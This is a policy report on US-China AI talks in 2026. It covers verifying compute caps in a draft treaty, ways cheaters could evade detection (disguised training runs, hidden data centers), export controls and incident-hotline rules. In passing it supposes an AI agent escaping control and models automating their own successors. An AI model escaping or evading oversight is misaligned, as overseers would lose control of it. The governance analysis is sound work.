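Some of these periods have already passed, but the estimates assume someone is doing the work. In late 2025 Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on the chip-based tools since an estimate from early 2024, so they still expected them to take two to five more years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found in April that proposals for international agreements still depended on mechanisms that "do not yet exist at governance grade", including reliable on-chip metering of computation.

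Harack and colleagues reach a similar judgment. They think states could not verify rules on what data centers compute if such rules took effect today, but could after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic: developers can train large models across many small sites, algorithms improve quickly, and armies use AI for secret work. Even so, they think it would be enough to install specialized checking hardware in data centers and build one data center that both sides have verified. For AI in weapons, they expect only limited verification even after five years. The principle on military decisions that Bessent described in November therefore falls in the area that is hardest to verify.

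States could move faster if they tolerated more intrusion. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often replace missing technology, so a government willing to let foreign inspectors live beside its data centers would not have to wait for secure chips. A government that refuses such access has a strong reason to fund research on the missing technology early.

The field next needs trials on real equipment. Baker and colleagues call for pilots, perhaps with volunteer companies or between government AI institutes, and for teams that try to defeat the tools. The power-meter studies of 2026 are a step toward this, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) continues that work. But a recording of one chip and a simulation of many cannot show how a meter would perform at a working data center.

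### One data center under the draft agreement

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets specific rules that these methods could be used to enforce. It would ban any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer) and require approval and monitoring for any run above 10^22 FLOP. It would also ban further training above 10^23 FLOP on models that existed when the agreement began. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared and monitored facility.

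How quickly a group of chips could reach the two main thresholds depends on its size. These figures assume that the chips run at about half their maximum speed:

| Power of the cluster, in H100s | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years |

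A Chinese company might run a finished chatbot in a data center as powerful as 10,000 H100s. Inspectors would start with sites of this size on the first day, partly to stop anyone from removing chips. Within 120 days, China would have to register the site's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. It would update the entry every 90 days. To move chips, the company would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval from the agreement's technical body. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction.

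Inspectors would then monitor the chips continuously, using some mixture of cameras, meters, logs and repeated jobs. If they could not tell what the chips were doing, the company would have to switch them off.

Suppose the company wants to train a translation model with 10^23 FLOP, which would take about three hours. It would first have to submit all its code and data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing, and the company could use only techniques from an approved list. The inspectors could examine the code and data under supervision but not take any data away. If the new model showed worrying abilities, the technical body could halt the run.

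Suppose the company secretly trains a model just above the 10^24 limit, which takes 28 hours at full power, or 0.3 percent of a year. Inspectors who relied on logs alone would have to account for about 99.7 percent of the chips' time to rule out a single violation, which seems very hard. A power meter looks more useful. Kimpson and colleagues needed about a day of readings to catch most of the best-disguised runs, and that disguise would stretch the training to between two and four days. They allowed one false alarm per thousand tests, so with one test a day this data center would set off a false alarm about every three years, but a thousand such sites would produce about one a day.

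The example also shows that the draft's limit is well below the scale the verification research addresses. Baker and colleagues designed their six layers to oversee thousands of chips working for several months. At the speeds in the table, even 2,000 H100s running for two months would perform about 10^25 FLOP, ten times the draft's limit. Other proposals set the limit higher, and Koopmanschap and Barten, who compared four, found limits from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A higher limit is much easier to check, but it also permits more powerful models.

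Finally, suppose American intelligence suspects that the company has a second, undeclared site. China would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The United States could then ask for a challenge inspection, which would give a team acceptable to both countries access within 24 hours. No country would have to accept more than 20 of these a year. But each inspection would need the consensus of the agreement's executive council. The council's only initial members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory.

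That is a serious weakness, though a veto would be informative. Baker and colleagues note that parties to an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. The consequences might be severe, because the draft allows states, as a last resort, to sabotage or attack facilities they believe are being used to build superintelligence. Inspectors would therefore need to be very sure that an alarm was real.

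### Where the checks could fail

Better algorithms weaken any fixed threshold. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and 16 H100s could train it in a week. A single invention can also reduce the computation needed suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, saved about as much as two years of ordinary progress.

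One response is to keep lowering the threshold, but each reduction would make smaller clusters matter, and those are harder to find. Under the draft, the head of the technical body could lower the threshold immediately for 30 days, after which both governments would have to agree.

A limit on training also does little about models that already exist. When Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025, they thought existing models were not obviously capable of doing much to advance the creation of superintelligence. In September 2026, the Center for American Progress reported that a leading lab said its models were already helping to automate the development of their successors. If that is true, inspectors would have to check what existing models are doing as well as whether anyone is training a new one. Scher and colleagues concede that checking what models are doing is much harder. This is a good reason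 to begin soon, but also a reason to doubt that a cap on training would be enough.

Hidden clusters are the most immediate problem. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding undeclared chips is the first part of verification to fail as the relevant clusters shrink. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use similar cooling equipment to a hospital, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a state made a real effort to hide them.

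The chips for such a site may already be available. Researchers have traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect many of the others to be traceable too, but that would still leave around a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, which is also developing its own chip industry. Sales records are therefore likely to be least complete for China, the country American inspectors would most want to check.

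The danger from hidden chips depends on where the compute limit is set. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could break a limit of 10^24 FLOP in 12 days but would need about 32 years to reach 10^27. The danger should also shrink over time if inspectors track every new chip from the factory, because AI chips are typically useful for only a few years. States would therefore be most exposed in the first years of an agreement.

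Inspections could also leak secrets. Harack and colleagues describe a tradeoff in which the openness a state needs to prove its compliance may make it less secure. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that attackers have used physical signals similar to the power measurements to recover the design and even the weights of AI models. A probe that is good enough to catch secret training might therefore also work for spying.

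Cruder instruments would partly solve this problem. The facility meter in Kimpson and colleagues' simulation needs only two readings a second, while the probe on the single chip took ten million a second, so the meter should reveal far less. The draft also allows less physical access and more automated checks at sensitive sites. Even if neither side trusted the other's promises, both would still have to believe that the shared equipment contained no back door.

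Limits on research are the hardest to verify. Scher and colleagues want them because a cap on computation cannot stay effective for long if algorithms keep improving. But research can't be detected by the heat it gives off, and a small team can do it with ordinary computers. The draft relies mainly on interviews with researchers, records of where they work, and American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so intelligence agencies could plausibly keep track of many of them. Inspectors might also notice a forbidden technique if it were used in a monitored training run.

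This approach will probably weaken as AI does more of the research, because a secret project would need fewer people who might reveal it. Scher and colleagues accept that small efforts could escape notice. A cap on training without limits on research would be easier to verify, but if algorithms kept improving at the rate they cite, negotiators would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds every year to hold AI at the same level.

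## The case for talking without committing

Verification helps only if it catches cheating in time, and some American analysts doubt that it would. They want Washington to talk to Beijing about AI but not to sign limits, at least for now, and the US government takes a similar view. Talks have some value even without an agreement. Former officials quoted by Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, said talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

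### How a promise can hurt the side that keeps it

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, published *AI Dialogue with China* the week before the May 2026 summit in Beijing. Its headline advises, "Talk, But Don't Sign Anything." The institute fears that American companies would obey a limit while a Chinese rival secretly broke it, and that Washington would find out too late to catch up.

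This argument applies when keeping a promise requires sacrifice, when breaking it brings an advantage, and when a state can hide its cheating long enough to use that advantage. The think tank's evidence comes from two treaties.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. It allowed Japan three tons for every five it allowed Britain or the United States. The treaty seemed to work for about a decade, but in 1934 Japan announced it was leaving. According to the R Street Institute, the other countries then found they had spent years shaping their navies around limits that Japan no longer recognized.

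The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing or stockpiling biological and toxin weapons. The Soviet Union signed it but secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programs in history. The think tank considers this the worse failure because the countries that complied did not expect the cheating.

It blames both failures on weak verification and how little states lost by defecting, but weak verification doesn't explain the naval case. Japan left openly, and better inspections would not have kept it in. The treaty required two years' notice, so its limits stayed in force until the end of 1936. The important factor was how quickly the other navies could rebuild. In this respect a cap on AI training looks safer than a cap on battleships, which took years to build. A country that had obeyed the training cap would still own its data centers and could soon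 start a large training run. It would have more catching up to do if the agreement had also restricted research.

The biological weapons case is closer to the fear of secret AI training. But the convention has no inspection system, so its failure is poor evidence about agreements that have one. The United States had also renounced biological weapons on its own in 1969, so the treaty took away little that it still wanted. A cap on training would require American companies to give up far more, so one-sided compliance would be more dangerous for AI than it was for biological weapons.

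The R Street Institute also argues that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage. A model's parameter count (the number of its internal settings) is a poor guide to what it can do, and a research program that complies with a treaty looks the same as one that violates it. This argument is mostly right about research but too strong about training, since inspectors can count chips and measure their power use, though they might miss hidden sites. Tonnage was an imperfect measure too. The think tank says the naval treaty only reorganized the competition, and a cap on training could do the same by making better algorithms more valuable.

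The think tank's evidence supports only part of its advice. The Soviet case is evidence against limits that nobody can check, but the think tank opposes all enforceable limits because rivals could use American restraint to catch up. It still supports crisis channels, talks on shared concerns and a consensus on military AI, none of which would slow American companies. The incident channel agreed in September and the principle on military decisions that Bessent described in November are both measures of this kind.

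### McGuire's case for a bigger lead first

Chris McGuire supports signing limits eventually, but he is more cautious than MacCarthy and Schonander's summary suggests. He led AI policy toward China on Biden's National Security Council and had earlier worked on arms control with Russia at the State Department. Before the May summit, he wrote in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Trump should not seek an agreement there, but should "create the conditions for such an agreement down the road." He argued that talks should, for now, cover only safety and leave out export controls.

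McGuire accepts that both countries would suffer if terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon, and that addressing such risks will eventually take cooperation. But McGuire thinks Beijing worries more about falling behind than about terrorists, and that it sees safety talks as a way to get American technology. McGuire estimated that China was then about eight months behind. While China hopes to close that gap, it is unlikely to accept a limit that keeps it in second place, or to obey one it had accepted.

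McGuire sees three ways to change this. Washington could loosen export controls, let China catch up and hope it then cooperates. It could wait for an AI emergency as frightening as the Cuban Missile Crisis. Or it could apply "maximum pressure" by closing the loopholes in export controls until the American lead grows to 18 or 24 months.

McGuire prefers maximum pressure. If China had no hope of catching up and feared American AI, it might welcome a deal that constrained the United States even modestly. It would also be more likely to comply, because superior American models would help Washington detect violations and retaliate. The American lead would therefore provide some of the verification that other researchers assign to inspectors, but only for the United States, since China would have no such advantage for checking American compliance.

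In September McGuire added, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, that Washington and Moscow reached nearly all their treaties limiting strategic capabilities when the two were roughly equal. The main exception is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. By then the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had concluded that his country could not afford to continue the arms race. McGuire finds no case in which the weaker state accepted limits on a critical technology while it still thought it could win.

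Only a handful of such treaties exist, and they can support more than one explanation. Harack and colleagues, for example, credit the same 1987 treaty to better ways of checking missiles. Both explanations could be right, and then a lead alone would not be enough.

McGuire's own evidence also suggests that pressure could backfire. McGuire reports that leading Chinese military strategists believe the Soviet Union's concessions in arms control contributed to its decline. Strategists who drew that lesson from Gorbachev may resist a deal even more if China falls further behind.

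McGuire also argues that Chinese leaders lack the sense of responsibility that the Cuban Missile Crisis gave American and Soviet leaders. An author who spent eight days visiting AI institutes and technology companies in four Chinese cities told The Wire China that people there raised AI safety unprompted. This is only mild evidence against McGuire, because those researchers and companies do not decide which agreements China signs.

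Mark Beall, writing in Townhall (2026) after a trip to China, argues that the United States should coordinate with China on a few narrow risks without waiting for a bigger lead. Above this "competition floor", the United States would tighten export controls and compete as hard as it could on models, chips and markets.

### The US government's reasons

The Trump administration also wants to stay ahead, but it has not said that a bigger lead would make it willing to sign limits. On May 14, during the Beijing summit, Bessent said that keeping the lead was "of utmost importance" and was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He also wanted to avoid stifling innovation.

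Bessent's November remarks fit this position. On November 10, Bessent offered to exchange ways of testing advanced models but also warned that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide", The Straits Times reported. Ten days later, Bessent described the American lead as the best defence and also said, according to AsiaOne, that competition would not affect the principle on military decisions. The United States can share testing methods and still stay ahead, but it could not easily accept a cap on its best models.

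Trump has been blunter. In early October he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six large American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on November 19, he opposed global regulation that could "control or stifle" AI, but acknowledged that AI's harmful elements needed careful management. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) contrasted this with Xi's call for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

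A global rule is different from a deal between two governments, so Trump's remarks in Shenzhen do not rule out a deal with China, though American officials would find it hard to propose one. Roytburg (2026) had already noted in September, in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, that the talks were going ahead while Trump publicly rejected guardrails.

### Critics in Congress

The main congressional critics object less to the dialogue than to what might come with it, such as chip sales. When asked at an event in May how the United States should approach AI talks with China, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, talked about chips. He said each one sold to China was "a little Chinese hacker" that could work against the Pentagon or distill American models by training a new model on their answers (The Star, *US House foreign affairs chair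 warns AI sales to China could make*, 2026).

Democrats on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee welcomed talks on keeping advanced models away from non-state actors. But they warned in their *Senate Foreign Relations Democrats Statement on Trump-Xi Summit* that such talks "cannot serve as a Trojan Horse for technological surrender" and called for strict enforcement of export controls. Neither they nor Mast asked Trump to stop the talks.

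American officials increasingly complain of model theft. On April 23 the White House accused China of "industrial-scale campaigns" to steal AI models, which the House Select Committee on China reported with approval in *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft* (2026). A joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) on November 20 concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and recommended penalizing those responsible. If the finding is right, McGuire's plan has another problem, because tighter chip controls alone would not stop China from regaining ground by copying American models.

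Other Democrats think the administration is doing too little. In September, 17 senators wrote to Trump asking him to negotiate a formal agreement, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that they proposed common rules for testing advanced models and asked him to consider a mutual pause in development. In November, Representative James Walkinshaw of Virginia made a simpler case for continuing the dialogue. He said China's Communist Party doesn't want rogue AI agents hacking its water authorities "any more than we do," according to Robles and DiMolfetta's *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress* (2026).

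### What would have to change

These positions imply different conditions for going beyond talks. The table shows whether each condition passes the test for a dependency, which is that it would still matter if both leaders sincerely wanted an agreement.

| Condition | Who wants it | Would it still matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that cheating would be detected | R Street Institute, by implication | Yes, for limits that are costly to keep |
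| A US lead that China cannot hope to close | McGuire | No; its main purpose is to make China willing |
| A continuing US lead | The US government | No |
| Technical experts on both delegations | R Street Institute; MacCarthy and Schonander | Yes, for comparing safety tests |
| An end to the theft of American models | Critics in Congress | No, though theft makes a deal harder to defend at home |

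The critics in Congress have not formally made an end to theft a condition for talks, but they and the White House raise that demand more directly than any other. It would be hard to tell when China had met it, because distillation uses ordinary questions and answers, and a company that stopped could start again at any time.

The demand for technical experts is much easier to check, because anyone can read a list of delegates. It arose from the 2024 Geneva talks, which MacCarthy and Schonander think drifted into politics and trade because the Americans sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The R Street Institute similarly objects to Washington's choice of the Treasury to lead the current talks. It fears that finance officials will agree to binding commitments because such commitments look good at the end of a summit.

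Bringing in experts carries a risk, however. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) found that nontechnical topics carry less risk of speeding up Chinese AI. Its examples include lessons from running a safety institute and the definition of red lines, which MacCarthy and Schonander would postpone. They differ because RAND was concerned about technology leaks, whereas MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep the exchange from turning into a negotiation.

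### Replies to the skeptics

McGuire's plan depends on a lead that may not grow. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which a joint US–UK government assessment put about six months behind American models in cyber capabilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. In September McGuire put the overall gap at between six months and a year. These estimates measure different things, so they do not establish a trend, but both are well short of 18 months.

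Export controls may not widen the gap enough. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of Western technology controls on the Soviet bloc, found that those controls did not stop Moscow from getting key technologies and described today's controls on China as similarly porous. McGuire replies that the loopholes are a policy choice. Washington has not applied maximum pressure consistently. During the May summit it cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to about ten Chinese firms, and in November it tightened the rules. But if the United States waits and its lead shrinks, it will have less leverage when it negotiates.

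Refusing limits is also risky. The R Street Institute compares a country that complies with one that cheats, but says little about what happens if both race ahead and one loses control of its AI. The Center for American Progress argues that research on controlling AI needs time above all, and that competition leaves little of it. Prescott (2026) warns in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* that, for this reason, the September summit may come to look like a "fatal blunder".

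McGuire's plan could provide some of that time, because a two-year lead would let American companies slow down without China overtaking them. But they might not, since they also compete with each other. And if loss of control is as close as some of those companies warn, it could happen before the lead has grown.

Finally, some promises do little harm to the side that keeps them, even if the other side doesn't. Suppose the United States and China agree to tell each other within a day when an AI agent escapes. If China hides an escape, the United States misses a warning, but it wouldn't have had that warning without the agreement either, and its companies have not slowed down. Keeping the promise still carries some risk, since American reports might reveal embarrassing failures or weaknesses in security. But the United States could stop reporting once it discovered that China had hidden an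 escape.

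## China's conditions for cooperation

Chinese officials often complain about US controls on advanced chips, but they have not publicly made lifting those controls a condition for talks on AI. When foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced the AI dialogue on May 19, 2026, the statement carried by Xinhua included no conditions. Beijing has openly tied talks to a dispute before, suspending arms-control talks in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan.

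### What Beijing has asked for

The nearest thing to a formal condition is the phrase "respect, fairness, and reciprocity." Guo used it on September 28 to describe the wider U.S.-China relationship, which includes the AI dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Guo was answering a reporter who had asked whether a dialogue between two countries was enough to govern AI worldwide, and added that China wants the United Nations to be the main channel.

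None of the three words has an agreed test for whether it has been met. Washington could call a one-for-one exchange of incident reports reciprocal, and Beijing could answer that nothing is reciprocal while the United States decides which chips China may buy. Chinese leaders also don't always apply the phrase to AI. In Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi applied it to the relationship as a whole and to cooperation on drugs, migration and fraud, but not to AI. His most pointed request was that the United States "do the right thing" on Taiwan.

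The Communist Party's official newspaper gave a fuller version of the Chinese position on June 1, in People's Daily's *推动人工智能成为中美合作的新疆域* (2026). The title calls for making AI a new area of cooperation between the two countries. Tian (2026), in *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says*, considered it one of Beijing's clearest accounts of how AI fits into the relationship. The Chinese text is milder than a list of demands:

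- *Equal treatment.* The commentary does not use the term. It says the two countries can benefit from each other's strengths "on the basis of mutual respect" (在相互尊重的基础上), accepts that they will compete, and hopes that the United States will meet China halfway.
- *Export controls.* It lists chip controls, investment restrictions and limits on cloud computing among the "real obstacles" (现实阻碍) to cooperation, and says they harm companies in both countries. It does not ask Washington to remove them before talks begin.
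- *Safety as a reason for containment.* It does not make this accusation. It accuses "some people" in the United States of politicizing and weaponizing AI, and says China will defend its right to develop against "suppression and containment."

The phrase "some people" allows criticism of American policy without blaming Trump, who had just agreed to the dialogue. Later that month, People's Daily Online (2026) similarly accused American institutions, companies and politicians of smearing China's AI industry and creating barriers to cooperation.

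Chinese officials come closer to alleging a pretext when they discuss chips. On November 12, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said the United States was overstretching the concept of national security and drawing up discriminatory lists, according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026). Her complaint was about security policy, not safety testing, though the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security.

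China issued its plainest ultimatum of the year on November 17, the day after Washington tightened the controls. Its commerce ministry said it would take countermeasures if the United States insisted on "going its own way," according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry also asked Washington to return to settling differences through consultation, and it did not threaten to leave the AI dialogue.

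### What Chinese scholars would add

Scholars have been more specific than officials. They do not speak for the government, but they help shape the debate in China, according to the AI Safety China newsletter's survey of reactions to the May summit, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy writes that Western governments expect rules and transparency to build trust gradually, whereas Chinese diplomacy more commonly treats trust as a precondition for cooperation. A Chinese official who thinks this way may see joint work on a sensitive technology as riskier than no joint work.

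Xiao calls "strategic mutual trust" on AI unrealistic and does not think cooperation can wait for it. She would organize cooperation around particular risks, "not to establish trust, but to reduce the probability of miscalculation." Her view is closer to that of Sheehan, who wants talks for the information they provide, than to that of MacCarthy and Schonander, who expect exchanges to build trust.

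In May, Xiao suggested comparing safety tests, agreeing on terms, setting up ways to communicate about incidents, and running joint or parallel exercises. In a parallel exercise, officials in Beijing and Washington could each work through the same imaginary accident and then compare what they did, without showing each other any models. The work on terms has a head start. Her center and Brookings have published three reports on AI terminology during 14 rounds of unofficial talks, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

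By September, Xiao thought the most promising subject was misuse by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors. The two governments could, for example, agree on which kinds of critical infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of AI-enabled cyber operations that neither would accept. She also wanted places where Chinese and American researchers could meet without worrying that doing so would make later travel harder.

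Xiao's main political request was that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. This is much easier to check than "mutual respect" because it only requires comparing the date of a restriction with the date of the dialogue. It would also leave existing controls in place. Xiao also criticized Beijing for not publicly setting out a clear agenda, which she wrote had left the United States to shape many of the proposed topics.

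Sun Chenghao, also at the Tsinghua center, proposes first asking Britain, France and Russia to adopt the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, then taking it to the United Nations. Experts outside government could discuss whether to extend it to other strategic weapons. Sun also proposes that the two countries break nuclear decision-making into steps and look for the risks of using AI at each one. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so the governments would need to agree on which uses to rule out. Trump and Xi were scheduled to meet Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen in November, which would have been a natural place to ask Russia to adopt the statement.

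Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai sets three principles for cooperation. The first is reciprocity, meaning that both sides exchange incident reports and testing methods, because China would not accept "being folded passively into" rules that the United States had written alone. The second is a scope limited to high-risk problems such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Cai also warns, as the *People's Daily* commentary does not, that AI security must not become an "all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange. The third is openness to developing countries.

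These scholars disagree on several points. Xiao would explore confidence-building measures for military AI, while Sun would build on the principles already agreed and not rush into substantive military talks. Researchers at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a foreign policy think tank in Beijing, argue that only China and the United States have the capacity and influence to lead the world toward effective governance. But Cai warns against a closed club of technological powers, and Sun says cooperation should not create a "G2." They disagree most about chips, which Xiao treats as part of the background to cooperation and some of Cai's colleagues treat as a test of whether cooperation is sincere.

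### Chips as a test of sincerity

Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by three research assistants at Cai's center, calls chips the most "readily verifiable test" of both sides' sincerity in the AI dialogue. Anyone can see whether Washington grants a license and whether the chips arrive, but the case of Nvidia's H200 shows that these outcomes are harder to interpret as evidence of sincerity than they seem.

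In January 2026 the US Commerce Department required that advanced chips sold to China pass through the United States for testing and that a share of the revenue go to the US government. In May the department cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. None had arrived by late May, and in September the licensed chips were still not being shipped, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

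Trump said China had chosen not to buy the chips because it wanted to develop its own. The Fudan researchers blame the American conditions. They say the detour for testing raises fears of tampering and back doors, and that a company accepting the terms also accepts Washington's authority over the supply chain. Both explanations could be true. The researchers also write that a sale depends on American license terms, Chinese regulators and the buyers' wishes, so a missing shipment isn't evidence of which government was insincere.

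The US tightened the controls again on November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil must apply for US licenses to get the most advanced chips, because American officials see a high risk that the chips will be diverted to China. The rule exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies, and rescinds a Biden-era global licensing rule that the Commerce Department was not enforcing.

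The rule also covers rented computing power. A Chinese developer that cannot buy chips can use a data center in Malaysia over the internet, without any chips entering China. Under the new rule, data centers anywhere in the world need a US license to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026).

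EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) gives a threshold of 12 million TPP, the US government's measure of chip processing performance, for some of this access. An H100 scores just under 16,000, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. Running at half speed, those chips would take about 15 days to reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The United States has in effect set a compute threshold for Chinese companies without China's consent and without a matching limit on its own companies.

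### Why Washington will not trade the controls for talks

American officials proposed the incident alert system at the September talks in New York but kept chip controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Their first reason is leverage. Bessent argues that China is willing to talk because of the American lead. If so, and if the controls help preserve that lead, giving them up to get a meeting would make little sense.

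A second reason is that a government can leave a dialogue at any time but cannot take back chips it has let companies ship. After the May summit, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it would be "dumb" to sell America's most advanced technology to a country that could copy it and leap ahead.

The controls may also improve safety, because developers whose safeguards American officials cannot inspect should produce fewer powerful models if they have fewer chips. In May the American AI company Anthropic warned that Chinese labs could narrow the gap with American labs to a few months through loopholes in the controls, computing power abroad and distillation. The November rule targets the use of computing power abroad. Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs, so it also has a commercial interest in the controls. The safety argument also assumes that American companies will use their lead carefully,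 but the rule does not require them to.

One Chinese reply is that the controls are losing their value over time. The Fudan researchers say that Chinese-made AI chips took more than 41 percent of the domestic market in 2025, and cite a Brookings report that the controls may speed up China's efforts to build its own supply chain. Cai raises a more basic objection, that the harder each country seeks security through a technological advantage, the less secure both may become.

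The first reply weakens China's complaint as well as the American case. If Chinese companies can soon manage without Nvidia, the controls are a poor reason for China to hold up cooperation on safety. If they will still need Nvidia, Washington is right that it has leverage.

The controls could cause more trouble later, when states have to declare their chips. Mao made her November 12 complaint while answering a question about reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University, in China, had obtained several H200s despite the controls. She said she was not aware of the case. Under a chip registry like the one in the draft treaty, China would have to declare any such chips, and American officials could use the list to trace the suppliers. That gives Beijing a reason to refuse disclosure even if it is willing to accept a limit. A promise not to use declarations to enforce export controls might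 solve the problem even if the controls stayed in place.

### Talks went ahead anyway

The two governments kept talking about AI in 2026 although the United States never met China's complaint about the controls:

| 2026 | Chip controls | AI diplomacy |
|---|---|---|
| May | US licenses some H200 sales, with conditions; no deliveries | Leaders agree to a dialogue |
| September | Licensed chips still not moving; controls off the agenda | New York talks; leaders agree on an incident channel |
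| November | US restricts rented computing power and chip sales to five more countries | Leaders meet; China reports a pledge of more AI cooperation |

China protested the November rule. Guo called it "typical economic coercion" and said it went against the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). But two days later Xi welcomed Trump warmly in Shenzhen, and the official account of their meeting did not mention chips.

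Beijing had reasons to hold back. In China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, said Chinese officials blame the latest controls on divisions inside the administration and see Trump as their best hope of stopping more. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) lends this view some support, also reporting that the administration was divided over chip sales. But the Commerce Department said the National Security Council and Bessent's Treasury, which leads the AI talks for Washington, had written the new rule.

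Politics in Washington may have influenced the rule's timing as much as China did. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), linked the rule to reports that the Commerce Department had ignored chip smuggling, but also noted that Trump often takes or threatens action on technology before meeting Xi. Whatever the reason, the rule was the kind of step that Xiao had asked governments to avoid. The leaders still met, so her condition was not necessary for a summit, but it may matter for working-level talks. The rule could have delayed the unconfirmed November round, though no official has said so.

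China also has ways to retaliate outside the AI dialogue. Its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November, and the trade truce runs only until January 10. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of the Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, expected the two sides to look for early results in farm trade, which he thought could build trust more easily than AI or chips.

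This shows that China will talk while the controls remain, but China might still refuse limits on its AI under the same controls, because a dialogue restricts it far less than a cap on training would.

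## Can rivals agree on which AI incidents to report?

The incident channel is the most concrete thing the United States and China have agreed on about AI, but neither government has publicly explained what counts as an incident. Calls for such a line go back at least to *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024), which appeared three weeks after the Geneva talks. Installing the line is easy. Writing rules that tell an official when to use it and what to say is harder, and the rules have to cover eight things:

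- *A definition.* Both sides need to mean the same events by "AI incident". A criminal who uses a chatbot to write a phishing email might or might not count.
- *A threshold.* Small failures happen every day, so the rules need a level of harm or danger above which a government should call.
- *Contacts.* Each capital needs named officials on call at all hours who understand the technology and have the authority to speak.
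- *A time limit.* The rules also have to fix when the clock starts, because a developer may discover an incident weeks after it began.
- *A first message.* A short standard form saves officials from arguing over wording while an AI agent is still running.
- *Authentication.* Whoever answers has to be sure that the caller speaks for the other government and isn't a criminal with a cloned voice.
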